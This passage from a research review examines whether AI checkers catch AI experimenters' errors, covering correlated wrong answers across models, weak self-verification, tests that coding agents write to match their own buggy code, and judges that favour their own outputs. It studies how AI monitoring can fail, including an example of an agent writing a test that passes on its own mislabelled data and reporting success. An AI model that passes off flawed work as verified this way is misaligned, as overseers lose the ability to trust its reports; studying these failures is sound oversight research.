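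Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, did so on 97% of the questions they both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87%, and the questions they both missed made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. Someone who picked them as independent checkers because they came from different companies would, in effect, have had only one checker.

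Kim and colleagues ran a regression across all pairs of models to see which factors are associated with high agreement. On the Hugging Face data, it predicts 40% agreement on wrong answers for two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures. The prediction is 54% if they share both a developer and an architecture. (Many models on this leaderboard are adapted from someone else's base model, so a shared architecture often means shared ancestry.) If the developers and architectures differ but both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction is 45%.

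On HELM, accuracy matters far more than the developer. A shared developer raises the predicted rate from 60% to 62%, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in both models raises it to 74%. The HELM regression has no term for architecture, which many of these developers don't disclose. The regressions explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, so much depends on things that Kim and colleagues couldn't observe.

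They then tried using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. This can distort the scores, as an invented example shows. The key model is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60, and 16 of its errors are on questions that the key model also gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 10 of those 16, the weaker model gains 10 points. It loses four points for the questions that it got right and the key model got wrong, so it scores 66 instead of 60. A better model is right on 90. Eight of its errors are on questions that the key model also gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer on five of them. The better model gains five points but loses 12 for the questions that it got right and the key model got wrong, so it scores 83 instead of 90.

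Kim and colleagues found that every key model they plotted on HELM inflated the scores of weaker models, particularly those from its own developer, and understated the scores of stronger ones. Grading an experimenter by whether a replicator gets the same result has the same flaw, because an experimenter that is better than its replicator will look worse than it is.

### Better models, more similar errors

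The link with accuracy is the most worrying of these results, and Goel and colleagues also found it using a different measure, CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer, so similarities between one company's models can't explain the result. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA on both a broad knowledge test and a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The trend held in all 14 subjects of the knowledge test and in most of the reasoning tasks.

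Goel and colleagues also found the trend when they counted only each model's top answer and when they used error consistency. It therefore does not seem to be fully explained by any greater confidence among more accurate models, which would raise CAPA by itself. The trend did not appear with Jensen-Shannon distance, which was flat and very noisy. That measure compares the models' probabilities directly and does not adjust for accuracy.

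If the trend continues, upgrading both the experimenter and the checker will reduce errors, but the checker will catch a smaller share of those that remain than one would expect from its improved accuracy.

### Measurements from 2026

The models in both of these studies, and in a newer study of forecasting, are several generations behind the ones that now run and check experiments. In the newer study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise". Leaving out questions whose answers were probably in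 the models' training data hardly changed the correlations.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because all three errors on a question are calculated by subtracting the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters give an average probability of 65% to events that happen and 35% to those that don't. Each forecaster's estimates also vary randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors still correlate at 0.75, because both tend to be too low for events that happen and too high for events that don't. Their overall accuracy is about the same as Claude's in the study, so most of the reported correlation could come from ordinary uncertainty about the future. Spiro compares the reported correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research, but a fair comparison would need people's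 errors on these same questions, calculated in the same way.

The voting study by Li and Hai is better evidence about checkers, because its models did something like reviewing. Twenty-eight models each voted four times on whether to approve or reject each of 1,557 items, for a total of 174,384 votes. The items were factual claims paired with a piece of evidence, answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions, worked maths solutions, and short programs. Half of the maths solutions contained a planted arithmetic error, and 157 of the 357 programs contained a change that made them fail a test.

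Asking the same model again hardly helped. With a setting that let answers vary between runs, the median latent correlation between two runs of one model was 1.00 (mean 0.84), and a majority vote of three runs reduced the expected loss by only 0.001. Between openly available models from different families, the latent correlation averaged 0.58 on sound items and 0.60 on flawed ones. At a latent correlation of 0.6, two checkers that each miss 20% of errors will both miss about 10% of all errors.

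Eight of the 28 models were commercial or otherwise larger models from eight developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On flawed items, their latent correlation was 0.78 for misconceptions and 0.90 for factual claims. At a correlation of 0.78, two models that each miss 20% of errors would miss about 12.6% of errors in common. These correlations rest on very few of the 28 pairs that eight models make, because the method fails for models that approve or reject nearly everything. Ten pairs remained for misconceptions, three for factual claims and none for code.

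All of these votes were one-word verdicts. When Li and Hai let models reason step by step first, the average correlation among the openly available models fell by 0.13 to 0.36, depending on the task. Some of this fall came from a change in which pairs could be measured. Among pairs that could be measured both with and without reasoning, correlation clearly fell only on factual claims (by 0.19) and misconceptions (by 0.11). Correlation among the eight larger models barely changed, at 0.76 and 0.84, but there were too few pairs to rule out a moderate fall.

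Reasoning also made a single model's repeated verdicts less alike. In a test of five models on factual claims, it lowered the correlation between runs of one model from 1.00 to 0.80. The verdicts of different models reasoning about claims from the same set correlated at 0.38, so a different model still gave a much more independent second opinion than a second run of the same model.

### Could the overlap be an artefact?

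Some of this agreement may have little to do with how the models were built, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If three quarters of all errors on a four-option question go to one plausible option, and the other two wrong options share the rest equally, two unrelated models will choose the same wrong answer on 59% of the questions they both get wrong. That is almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues found on HELM. People might well choose the same option too, but the leaderboards don't include people's answers. If an option misleads every available checker, none of them will catch the error, whatever the reason, but the reason determines whether adding another model would help.

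Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem for the trend with accuracy, because a small number of them could make better models look as if they err alike even if their real errors are unrelated. When the key is wrong, two good models both give the true answer, and the leaderboard records the same "error" for both. Suppose 3% of keys are wrong and two models with unrelated errors are each truly right 90% of the time. Their measured agreement on wrong answers rises from 33% to about 73%. For two models that are right half the time, it rises only to 34%.

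Li and Hai's planted errors partly test whether bad answer keys explain the correlations, since a program that fails its test is faulty regardless of anyone's judgement. The average magnitude of the latent correlations was between 0.40 and 0.64 in every task, including maths and code. Bad keys therefore can't fully explain the correlations among the smaller models, which supply most of the pairs. They could still be inflating the correlations of 0.78 and 0.90 among the larger models, because those figures come from the two tasks where the labels depend on human judgement.

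A preference for certain answer letters can also look like shared ignorance. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had 24 models answer 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options to new letters each time. After statistically accounting for each model's overall skill and each question's difficulty, Ali looked for groups of questions that models still tended to get right or wrong together. Whether a question fell into the largest group depended on the letter of its correct answer and hardly at all on the question itself. Most of this pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time.

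Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in all four positions. A slight excess remained, barely significant at the 5% level. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's account of why separate programs fail together, because little detectable overlap remains in which questions these models miss once the calculation allows for skill and difficulty. The test could have missed a fair amount of overlap, because in simulations it detected a second skill half as strong as the main one only about a fifth of the time. It also records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it can't detect two models choosing the same wrong option.

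Goel and colleagues tested difficulty another way and concluded instead that it doesn't explain the trend in CAPA with model capability. They found that CAPA was about the same on easy and hard questions, with a slight rise on the hardest. But they called a question hard if few of the models answered it correctly, so they measured difficulty using the same failures it was supposed to explain.

It would be better to judge difficulty by a standard outside the models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, estimated the difficulty of 35,550 questions from the failures of 30 models, giving more weight to failures by strong ones. Twenty people then judged which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. Their consensus matched the estimates 90% of the time, but matched a simple count of how many models failed only 63% of the time. Questions that strong models get wrong seem to be ones that people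 find hard, but the agreement depends a lot on how one measures difficulty.

### Does a different family help?

Task difficulty would explain why models from different companies fail on the same tasks. If it were the only cause, a checker from another model family would do no better than an equally accurate one from the experimenter's own family. The studies disagree on whether it does better.

Kim and colleagues found clear effects of developer and architecture, at least on the Hugging Face data, but Li and Hai did not. In Li and Hai's data, pairs of models from the same family had an average latent correlation of 0.48 on flawed items, compared with 0.60 for pairs from different families. Those groups differ in size, ability and task. After adjustment for ability and task, the family effect was −0.06 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.06), which is compatible with no effect or a small one in either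 direction.

This finding is weaker than it sounds. Judging by Li and Hai's list of openly available models, 15 of the 21 possible same-family pairs are combinations of six Qwen models, ranging from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. The comparison therefore mostly tests whether small Qwen models make the same mistakes as large ones. It can't show whether family matters among the eight larger models, because each comes from a different developer.

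The two studies also measure different things. Li and Hai's models could only approve or reject, while Kim and colleagues recorded which wrong option each model chose. Both results would hold if a shared origin had little effect on which questions two models get wrong but a larger effect on which wrong answers they give. Ali's results fit this explanation fairly well. The slight excess he found disappeared when he kept only one model from each group of close relatives, and it depended mainly on two pairs of successive releases, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. So when answers were scored only as right or wrong, the excess came mainly from close versions of the same model rather than from families in general. If this explanation is correct, using models from different families would help replication, where the danger is that two models produce the same wrong number,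 more than it would help review. The explanation is only a conjecture, since the studies also differ in their models and questions.

Zhang and colleagues report that model families keep a characteristic pattern as their models grow. Three Llama models had accuracies of 51%, 21% and 10%, but easy questions made up 60% to 63% of each model's correct answers. This resemblance is weak, because two models can have the same mix of easy and hard correct answers while failing on different questions.

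Recent models do show some signs of traits shared within a model family. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests with an impossible premise hidden among numbers. In some requests, a prerequisite is missing (carrying water in a slotted spoon). In others, the surroundings make the plan impossible (using a lighter 50 metres under water), the plan defies time or biology (buying umbrellas to prevent yesterday's rain), or it breaks a rule (paying with a photograph of banknotes). The table gives the share of requests in which each model spotted the problem and refused to go along.

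| Model | Missing prerequisite | Wrong surroundings | Time or biology | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27% | 38% | 49% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 46% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 33% | 42% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 39% | 43% | 46% |

Both Claude models did worst on missing prerequisites, the category where GPT-5.5 did best. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 both did worst on wrong surroundings. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 therefore have the kind of opposite strengths that Popov and Littlewood's argument for forced diversity calls for, though their overall scores of 55% and 46% don't show this. These category averages also don't show whether two models failed on the same requests. Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had failed, so the failure rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

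### Possible causes

Developers train their models on much of the same public web text, so the models may repeat the same falsehoods. Nearly everybody mentions this cause, but direct evidence for it is thin. Spiro found that the models' tendency to guess too high or too low on different topics had a correlation of 0.87 with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared. He takes this as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training data. But the correlation covers only five topics and isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). A better test would compare pairs of models by how much training text they share, but outsiders rarely have the information to do that.

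Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another (the teacher), could pass the teacher's mistakes to a rival company's model. text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 make nearly identical errors, which could be because one learned from the other or because both ran on the same underlying model. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to avoid the effects of distillation, but a company can also train its model on a competitor's outputs. None of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained with and without a common teacher, so the argument that distillation causes shared errors still rests mostly on its plausibility.

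The evidence that similar post-training leads to shared mistakes is somewhat better. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises more steeply with capability among instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, than among base models. They also compared versions of Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral with about seven or eight billion parameters. The base version of Falcon3 had a CAPA of 0.04 with Llama and 0.02 with Mistral, while the instruction-tuned versions had 0.17 and 0.16. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may be using similar instruction data. But instruction tuning can also make a model more confident, and CAPA rises when two models give more probability to the same favourite answers, so part of the increase may not reflect new shared mistakes.

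The same comparison included a version of Falcon3 that uses the Mamba architecture instead of the usual transformer. Among base models, the two Falcon3 versions were more alike (0.06) than either was to Llama or Mistral. Changing the architecture alone probably won't make a checker much more independent. The comparison covered only a handful of small models, and Goel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. They add that proving the effects of similarity would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

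Prompts are much easier to vary, and Ali tested their effect by running single models through a test many times. When he drew each answer independently, he could detect no groups of questions that went right or wrong together across runs. When he began every question in a run with the same five worked examples, and changed the examples between runs, such groups appeared in both models he tried. One of them, Llama-3-8B, was copying the answer letters from the examples. An experimenter and a checker that start from the same examples could pick up the same bias, even if they have nothing else in common.

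## Experiments on whether a model catches its own family's errors

Two models that give the same wrong answers may still be able to check each other. When reading a finished answer, a checker may notice a mistake it would have made itself, as people often do with someone else's work. A more direct test of this is to have one model (the solver) answer questions with known answers, show its answers to a second model, and count how many of the wrong ones the second model approves.

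### The same model, a relative or a stranger

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models catch their own family's errors, using 37 openly available models and nine sets of problems, including Sudoku puzzles, competition mathematics and science questions. Each checker saw the problem and the solver's answer, then reasoned step by step before judging the answer correct or incorrect. The solver was the checker itself, another model from its family, or a model from a different family.

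They measured the benefit as verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver's accuracy

Precision is the share of approved answers that are right. If the solver is right with probability a, and the checker approves a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, precision is a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f).

A checker can be very accurate and add almost nothing. Suppose a solver gets 900 of 1,000 questions right.

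| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 900) | 882 | 765 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 100) | 80 | 20 |
| Checker's accuracy | 90.2% | 84.5% |
| Precision | 91.7% | 97.5% |
| Verifier gain | 1.7 points | 7.5 points |

The lenient checker is more accurate overall because most answers are right and it approves nearly everything, but the strict checker's approval is much stronger evidence that an answer is right.

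Lu and colleagues interpret verifier gain as the improvement from making the solver try again until the checker approves. This interpretation is exact only if the questions are about equally hard. If the solver always fails on the same 100 questions, it will keep producing wrong answers until the strict checker accepts one, and its accuracy will stay at 90%. In tests on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts, verifier gain predicted which pairs improved most. But a laboratory that has an experimenter redo work until the checker approves it should expect less improvement on its hardest problems than the formula predicts.

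Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of other families. Among the 21 post-trained models, the better problem solvers approved more wrong answers from themselves and their own family than the weaker ones did, and slightly fewer from other families.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were, by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The more similar the solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong answers the checker approved, both within and between families.

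Their definition of a family is unusual. They count the base and post-trained versions of a model as two families, and their "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model. Some models counted as different families therefore share most of their early training, which may make the advantage of using a model from a truly different family look smaller than it is.

### Why strong models gain little from checking themselves

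Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work before they answer. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors left in a Qwen3 solution are mostly ones its own checking missed, so another check by the same model will probably miss them too. The same would apply to an AI experimenter that reviews its report before submitting it.

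The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Counting phrases measures how often a model mentions checking, which it can do without checking anything. The comparison also covers only four model families.

Differences in solver strength could explain part of the result. If a solver is right 95% of the time, checking can raise its accuracy by at most five points. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, but many of the solvers it checks from other families are much weaker, including one with only half a billion parameters. A strong solver's remaining errors may also be harder for any checker to detect. The averages that Lu and colleagues report don't separate these effects from a real tendency for models to miss their own mistakes.

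### Separating leniency from blindness

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does separate them. Six small, openly available models answered questions about medical images, such as which organ looks abnormal. Jin and colleagues kept the 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one, for 122,364 judgments. They ran each judgment in a fresh session and didn't tell the checker which model had written the answer.

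Suppose model A approves 80% of its own wrong answers. It may be lenient and approve 80% of every model's wrong answers, or its mistakes may be so plausible that every checker approves 80% of them. When all six models judge every answer, a statistical model can estimate each checker's leniency from its verdicts on all six models' errors, and the plausibility of each solver's errors from all six checkers' verdicts. The own-error effect is the difference between how often a model approves its own errors and how often these two estimates predict it would.

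All six models had one. Jin and colleagues report it as an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of wrong answers a checker approves for each one it rejects. The ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. What that means for acceptance rates depends on where the checker starts:

| Approval of other models' errors | Approval of its own, odds ratio 2.32 | Approval of its own, odds ratio 8.53 |
|---|---|---|
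| 20% | 37% | 68% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |

The average differences are smaller than these figures suggest. In a second test, with 1,200 answers of which half were correct, the models approved their own wrong answers 6 to 36 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, or about 18 points on average. For MedGemma, which had the odds ratio of 8.53, the difference was only 13 points. The odds ratio describes the effect on a given question, but on many questions a checker will approve or reject the answer whoever wrote it, which shrinks the average difference.

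The second test also shows that much of the effect isn't specific to errors. The models approved their own correct answers about 10 points more often than other models' correct answers. The extra effect on wrong answers therefore averaged about 7 points (95% interval 2 to 12), and it would average about 3 points without one model, Gemma-4.

A model may prefer its own answers, whether right or wrong, because it repeats the same judgment when it checks them. A model that answered "left lung", for example, will probably choose "left lung" again on review. Jin and colleagues say their results don't identify the mechanism, and that answer style could also contribute.

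Another of their tests supports the more mundane explanation. They took 1,503 wrong answers and had the model that gave each one solve the question again without seeing its first attempt. About 76% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it, 8% were right, and the rest were wrong in another way or unclear. Hiding the original result from a replicator, which is standard advice, prevents it from deferring to the experimenter, but a replicator that is the same model may well reach the same wrong result on its own.

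Jin and colleagues got better results by asking the model a narrower question. The model solved the problem again, turned any disagreement between its two answers into a specific question about the image, and answered that question without seeing either answer. This reduced false acceptance to 40%, compared with 59% for the best existing method they tried and 71% for a plain self-check. The model's success rates on right and wrong answers still averaged only 61%, when guessing would average 50%.

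These are small models working on images, so the 71% may not apply to the systems that now run experiments. The study also compares each model with all the others, so it doesn't show whether models from the same family share the effect. For example, when Google's Gemma-4 judges Google's MedGemma, the analysis treats MedGemma like any other model.

Self-checks do sometimes work. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had small models estimate the probability that their own multiple-choice answers were right. He scored the estimates by how often a right answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On difficult school science questions, Qwen-7B scored 0.89. On questions designed to trigger popular misconceptions, it scored 0.67, and a small DeepSeek model scored 0.49. A second look may catch a slip, but it's unlikely to correct something the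 model believes. (Two sets of questions can't establish this, and Phalod doesn't claim that they do.)

### Proofs by frontier models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on harder work, using errors the models had made themselves instead of planted ones. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were leading models at the time but are now several generations old, wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions. Most of the problems called for an open-ended argument. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They marked 780 steps as wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake.

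Gemini's errors seem to have been hard for every checker to spot. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs and caught a larger share of the errors in its own. All three checkers found Claude's errors easiest to catch. If the models had checked only their own proofs, Gemini's low score would have looked like blindness to its own errors. Gemini may have some of that blindness too, but Pandit and colleagues, unlike Jin and colleagues, don't estimate how much remains after accounting for how hard each model's errors are to catch.

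The checker's strength made a much larger difference than its family. Pandit and colleagues' published scores imply that Gemini approved about 21% of wrong steps and GPT-5 no more than that. Claude Sonnet 4 approved about 56%, GPT-4.1 about 86%, and Llama-3.3-70B about 90%. The weaker models also approved almost every correct step. On proofs this hard, approval from a checker that can't follow the argument is little evidence that a step is correct, whatever the checker's family.

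Longer reasoning also helped the open model gpt-oss-20B considerably, but a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts was hardly better than a single attempt, much as in Li and Hai's voting study.

Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking proofs tends to be easier than writing them, because the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. That standard is easy to meet, since a checker that approves every step judges the same share correctly as the solver wrote correctly. To exceed that share, a checker need only catch slightly more errors than the number of sound steps it wrongly rejects.

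### Tests by the model that wrote the program

Programmers check code with tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. Coding agents now often write both the program and its tests. If an agent misunderstands the task, the expected output in its tests may be the same wrong output that the program produces, so the program passes.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) tested whether a model catches fewer of its own faults when it writes tests after the code. They had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, write programs for tasks from three public benchmarks, and kept the programs that ran but gave wrong outputs. They left out faults that more than half of the benchmark's own tests exposed, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task. Tests that a model wrote from the task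 description before any code existed caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote after producing the faulty code. Making the model reason step by step appeared to make no difference.

Seeing the faulty program reduced the share of faults the tests caught by 11 percentage points. An easy remedy is to write the tests first, or in a session that has no access to the code. But even when the model hadn't seen the program, its tests missed three quarters of the faults. It may have missed some because it chose inputs that don't trigger the fault, as any tester might, and others because it misread the task in the same way twice.

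*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) suggests that the choice of inputs is only part of the problem. On code from five models, the tests caught at most about 30% of faults even when the model received inputs that triggered the fault and an explicit description of the intended behaviour. The model still had to work out the right output, and often couldn't. Testing a model from another family on the same programs would help show how much of the failure is shared.

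Buggy code can mislead a model that writes tests from it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one, as a useful test should. This is a share of tests, so it isn't comparable with the 14% of faults above. Many of the other tests expected the buggy behaviour. Coverage, the share of a program that its tests run, is a common measure of test quality, but it does little to reveal this problem. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) points out that coverage of buggy code doesn't necessarily indicate whether the tests will detect the bug. A test can run every line and still expect the wrong output.

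The same could easily happen with an experiment. An agent that mislabels a column in its analysis script may write a test that passes only if the column has that wrong label, and then report that all tests passed.

### A strong relative or a weaker stranger

A laboratory may have to choose between a strong checker from the experimenter's model family and a weaker one from another developer. The better choice is the one that would approve fewer of this experimenter's errors.

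If the relative approves 20% of errors in general but 37% of the experimenter's, which corresponds to the smallest own-error effect that Jin and colleagues found, then a stranger that approves 30% of errors, whether or not they are the experimenter's, is a weaker reviewer in general but a better one for this experimenter. With the largest effect, a stranger could approve up to 68% of errors and still be the better choice. These thresholds are probably too high, because Jin and colleagues measured models checking themselves, and a relative presumably shares fewer errors with the experimenter than an exact copy does.

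But the differences in strength can be even larger. By the same calculation, a reviewer from another family that approves 86% of errors, as GPT-4.1 did on the olympiad proofs, would catch fewer errors than the same-family reviewer even with the largest effect. A weaker reviewer from another family is therefore a good choice only when it can do the task reasonably well.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, examined strength and difference together. They measured how improbable the words of one model's answer were according to a second model. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more improbable by this measure than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is again chance.

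On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the score was almost unrelated to how much better the second model was. The highest scores came from models of similar size in different families. On trivia questions, a stronger second model helped. The average score was 0.78 for pairs with a large gap in ability and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the possibility that a second model of the same size may lack the same facts. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia and the two were almost equally accurate, the score was 0.42, worse than chance.

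Some of the individual results are less favourable to checkers from a different model family. When a small Llama model answered, a larger Llama model was the better checker on MMLU (0.82, compared with 0.79 for Qwen-7B), and the two tied at 0.65 on school mathematics, even though Qwen-7B solves 90% of those problems and the larger Llama only 61%. This may be partly because models in the same family phrase things similarly. A checker from another family can assign a low probability to a correct answer because it would have worded it differently.

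They also compared two more familiar kinds of check. When the second model estimated whether the answer was right without reasoning first, it scored an average of 0.60 on school mathematics and close to chance on the other tests. When it solved the problem itself and compared answers, it scored 0.90 on mathematics and between 0.76 and 0.79 on the other tests. The second method, a small-scale replication, was clearly better here, although the model would probably have reviewed answers better if it could have reasoned first.

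A reviewer from another model family may also reject more correct work than one from the same family. Gemini approved 93% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85% of those in GPT-5's.

None of these studies settles whether a weaker checker from another family catches more of a solver's errors than a stronger one from the solver's own family. That would require reporting how two such checkers do on the same errors, with no other differences between them. Lu and colleagues tested both kinds of checker, but their main results are averages over many solver-checker pairs. Gorbett and Jana never used a checker weaker than the solver. A laboratory choosing a checker would do better to collect a few hundred of its AI experimenter's past errors and count how many each candidate approves.

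### What an answer key leaves out

All of these tasks give the checker a defined question and one answer to judge. To find the leak in the fine-tuning experiment, a checker would have to think of comparing the test questions with the training data, and these tasks provide little evidence of whether it would.

The solver and checker in these studies also received a correct problem statement or image, so they could share a misunderstanding but not a contaminated dataset or a faulty grading script. Those flaws would mislead even a checker from another family, so the checker's family could matter less in real experiments, where the two may share files, than it did in these studies.

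On the other hand, most of these checkers could only read and reason. Running code would give a checker evidence that doesn't depend on its own reasoning about the answer, but a model that missed a problem while running the experiment may also choose the wrong checks to run.

In practice, checkers may also know which model wrote the report, which can change the verdict. A full report also has much more room for persuasive argument than a one-line answer about a chest X-ray.

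## Experiments on judges that favour their own or similar output

A judge is a model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Judges often prefer their own answers. This may be bias, but a strong model may also write better answers than its rivals, in which case a fair judge would prefer them too.

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and chooses its own 75 times. According to an answer key, its own answer was better on 60 questions and the rival's on 40. The judge chose its own answer on 55 of the 60 and on 20 of the 40. Most of its choices in its own favour were correct, but it still overrated itself by 15 percentage points, because it wrongly chose its own answer 20 times and wrongly chose the rival's only five times. When a judge is used to check work, the 20 errors in its own favour matter most, because each is a false acceptance.

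### Deciding which answer was better

An answer key makes it easy to check whether a judge's preference for its own answers is deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but that much of this preference was deserved because those answers were correct. Judges still sometimes favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they were bad at answering.

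Essays, advice and research reports have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had three models that weren't under test vote on each pair of answers. It measures a judge's bias with the DBG score, which is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers its own answer minus the share in which the three models prefer the judge's answer. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, slightly underrated itself against Llama-3.1-70B. It preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, while the three models preferred them 54.5% of the time. Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50% of the time, so comparing the two judges alone would have suggested mild self-preference by Qwen.

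The neutral models are an imperfect substitute for the truth. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the models gave one contestant 66% of the wins and the people gave it 63%, but the models and the people agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs. The method also can't detect shared mistakes, because the DBG score records no bias when the judge and all three neutral models choose the same wrong answer.

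Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for answer quality. Two strong models scored answers to 100 questions, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. They then measured how much more often a judge chose its own answer than predicted by a baseline that excluded its own answers. Stronger models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. However, the two scoring models differed by about half a point on average, so the answers in some pairs probably differed in quality.

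### Favouritism or guesswork

Even with a perfect answer key, a judge that picks its own wrong answer isn't necessarily favouring itself. A judge that couldn't answer a question itself may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and if it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time.

In the best-known early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models, including GPT-4, compare summaries of news articles. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more, so Panickssery and colleagues proposed that self-recognition partly causes self-preference.

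Later work supports the link between self-recognition and self-preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between a judge's preference for an answer and its belief that it had written that answer, in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, because a model asked to identify its own answer may just pick the one it agrees with.

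The claim that models unfairly favour their own summaries has held up less well. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for guessing. Whenever a judge's answer was worse than a rival's, they replaced it with a third model's answer to the same question, also worse than the rival's, and had the judge choose again. If the judge in the earlier example picks its own worse answer on 20 of 40 questions (50%) and the other model's worse answer on 18 (45%), five percentage points are due to favouritism and the other 45 to poor judgement.

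Roytburg and colleagues reran experiments from four earlier papers, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In the rerun of the summary experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own worse summaries about half the time. But they chose other models' worse summaries even more often, by 18 to 23 percentage points. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse.)

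The low average doesn't mean that strong judges are safe. On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, the excess grew steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 judge:

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54% | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 10 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 13 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 17 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62% | 19 points |

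Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23 points, while two Gemma judges had little or none. Each figure rests on between 50 and about 200 wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent but less precise results when they used only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The larger models' preference for their own answers therefore seems to depend on the wording or reasoning as well as the conclusion.

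Chen and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. Their DBG score was 41.7% for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 2.1% for one with 14 billion. Guessing could explain much of this. If a tiny model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it judges at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time, for a DBG score of 42%. On the same set of instructions, Roytburg and colleagues found that a Qwen model with half a billion parameters chose its own answer 49.8% of the time when that answer was worse, and chose other models' worse answers just as often.

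### Judges and similar models

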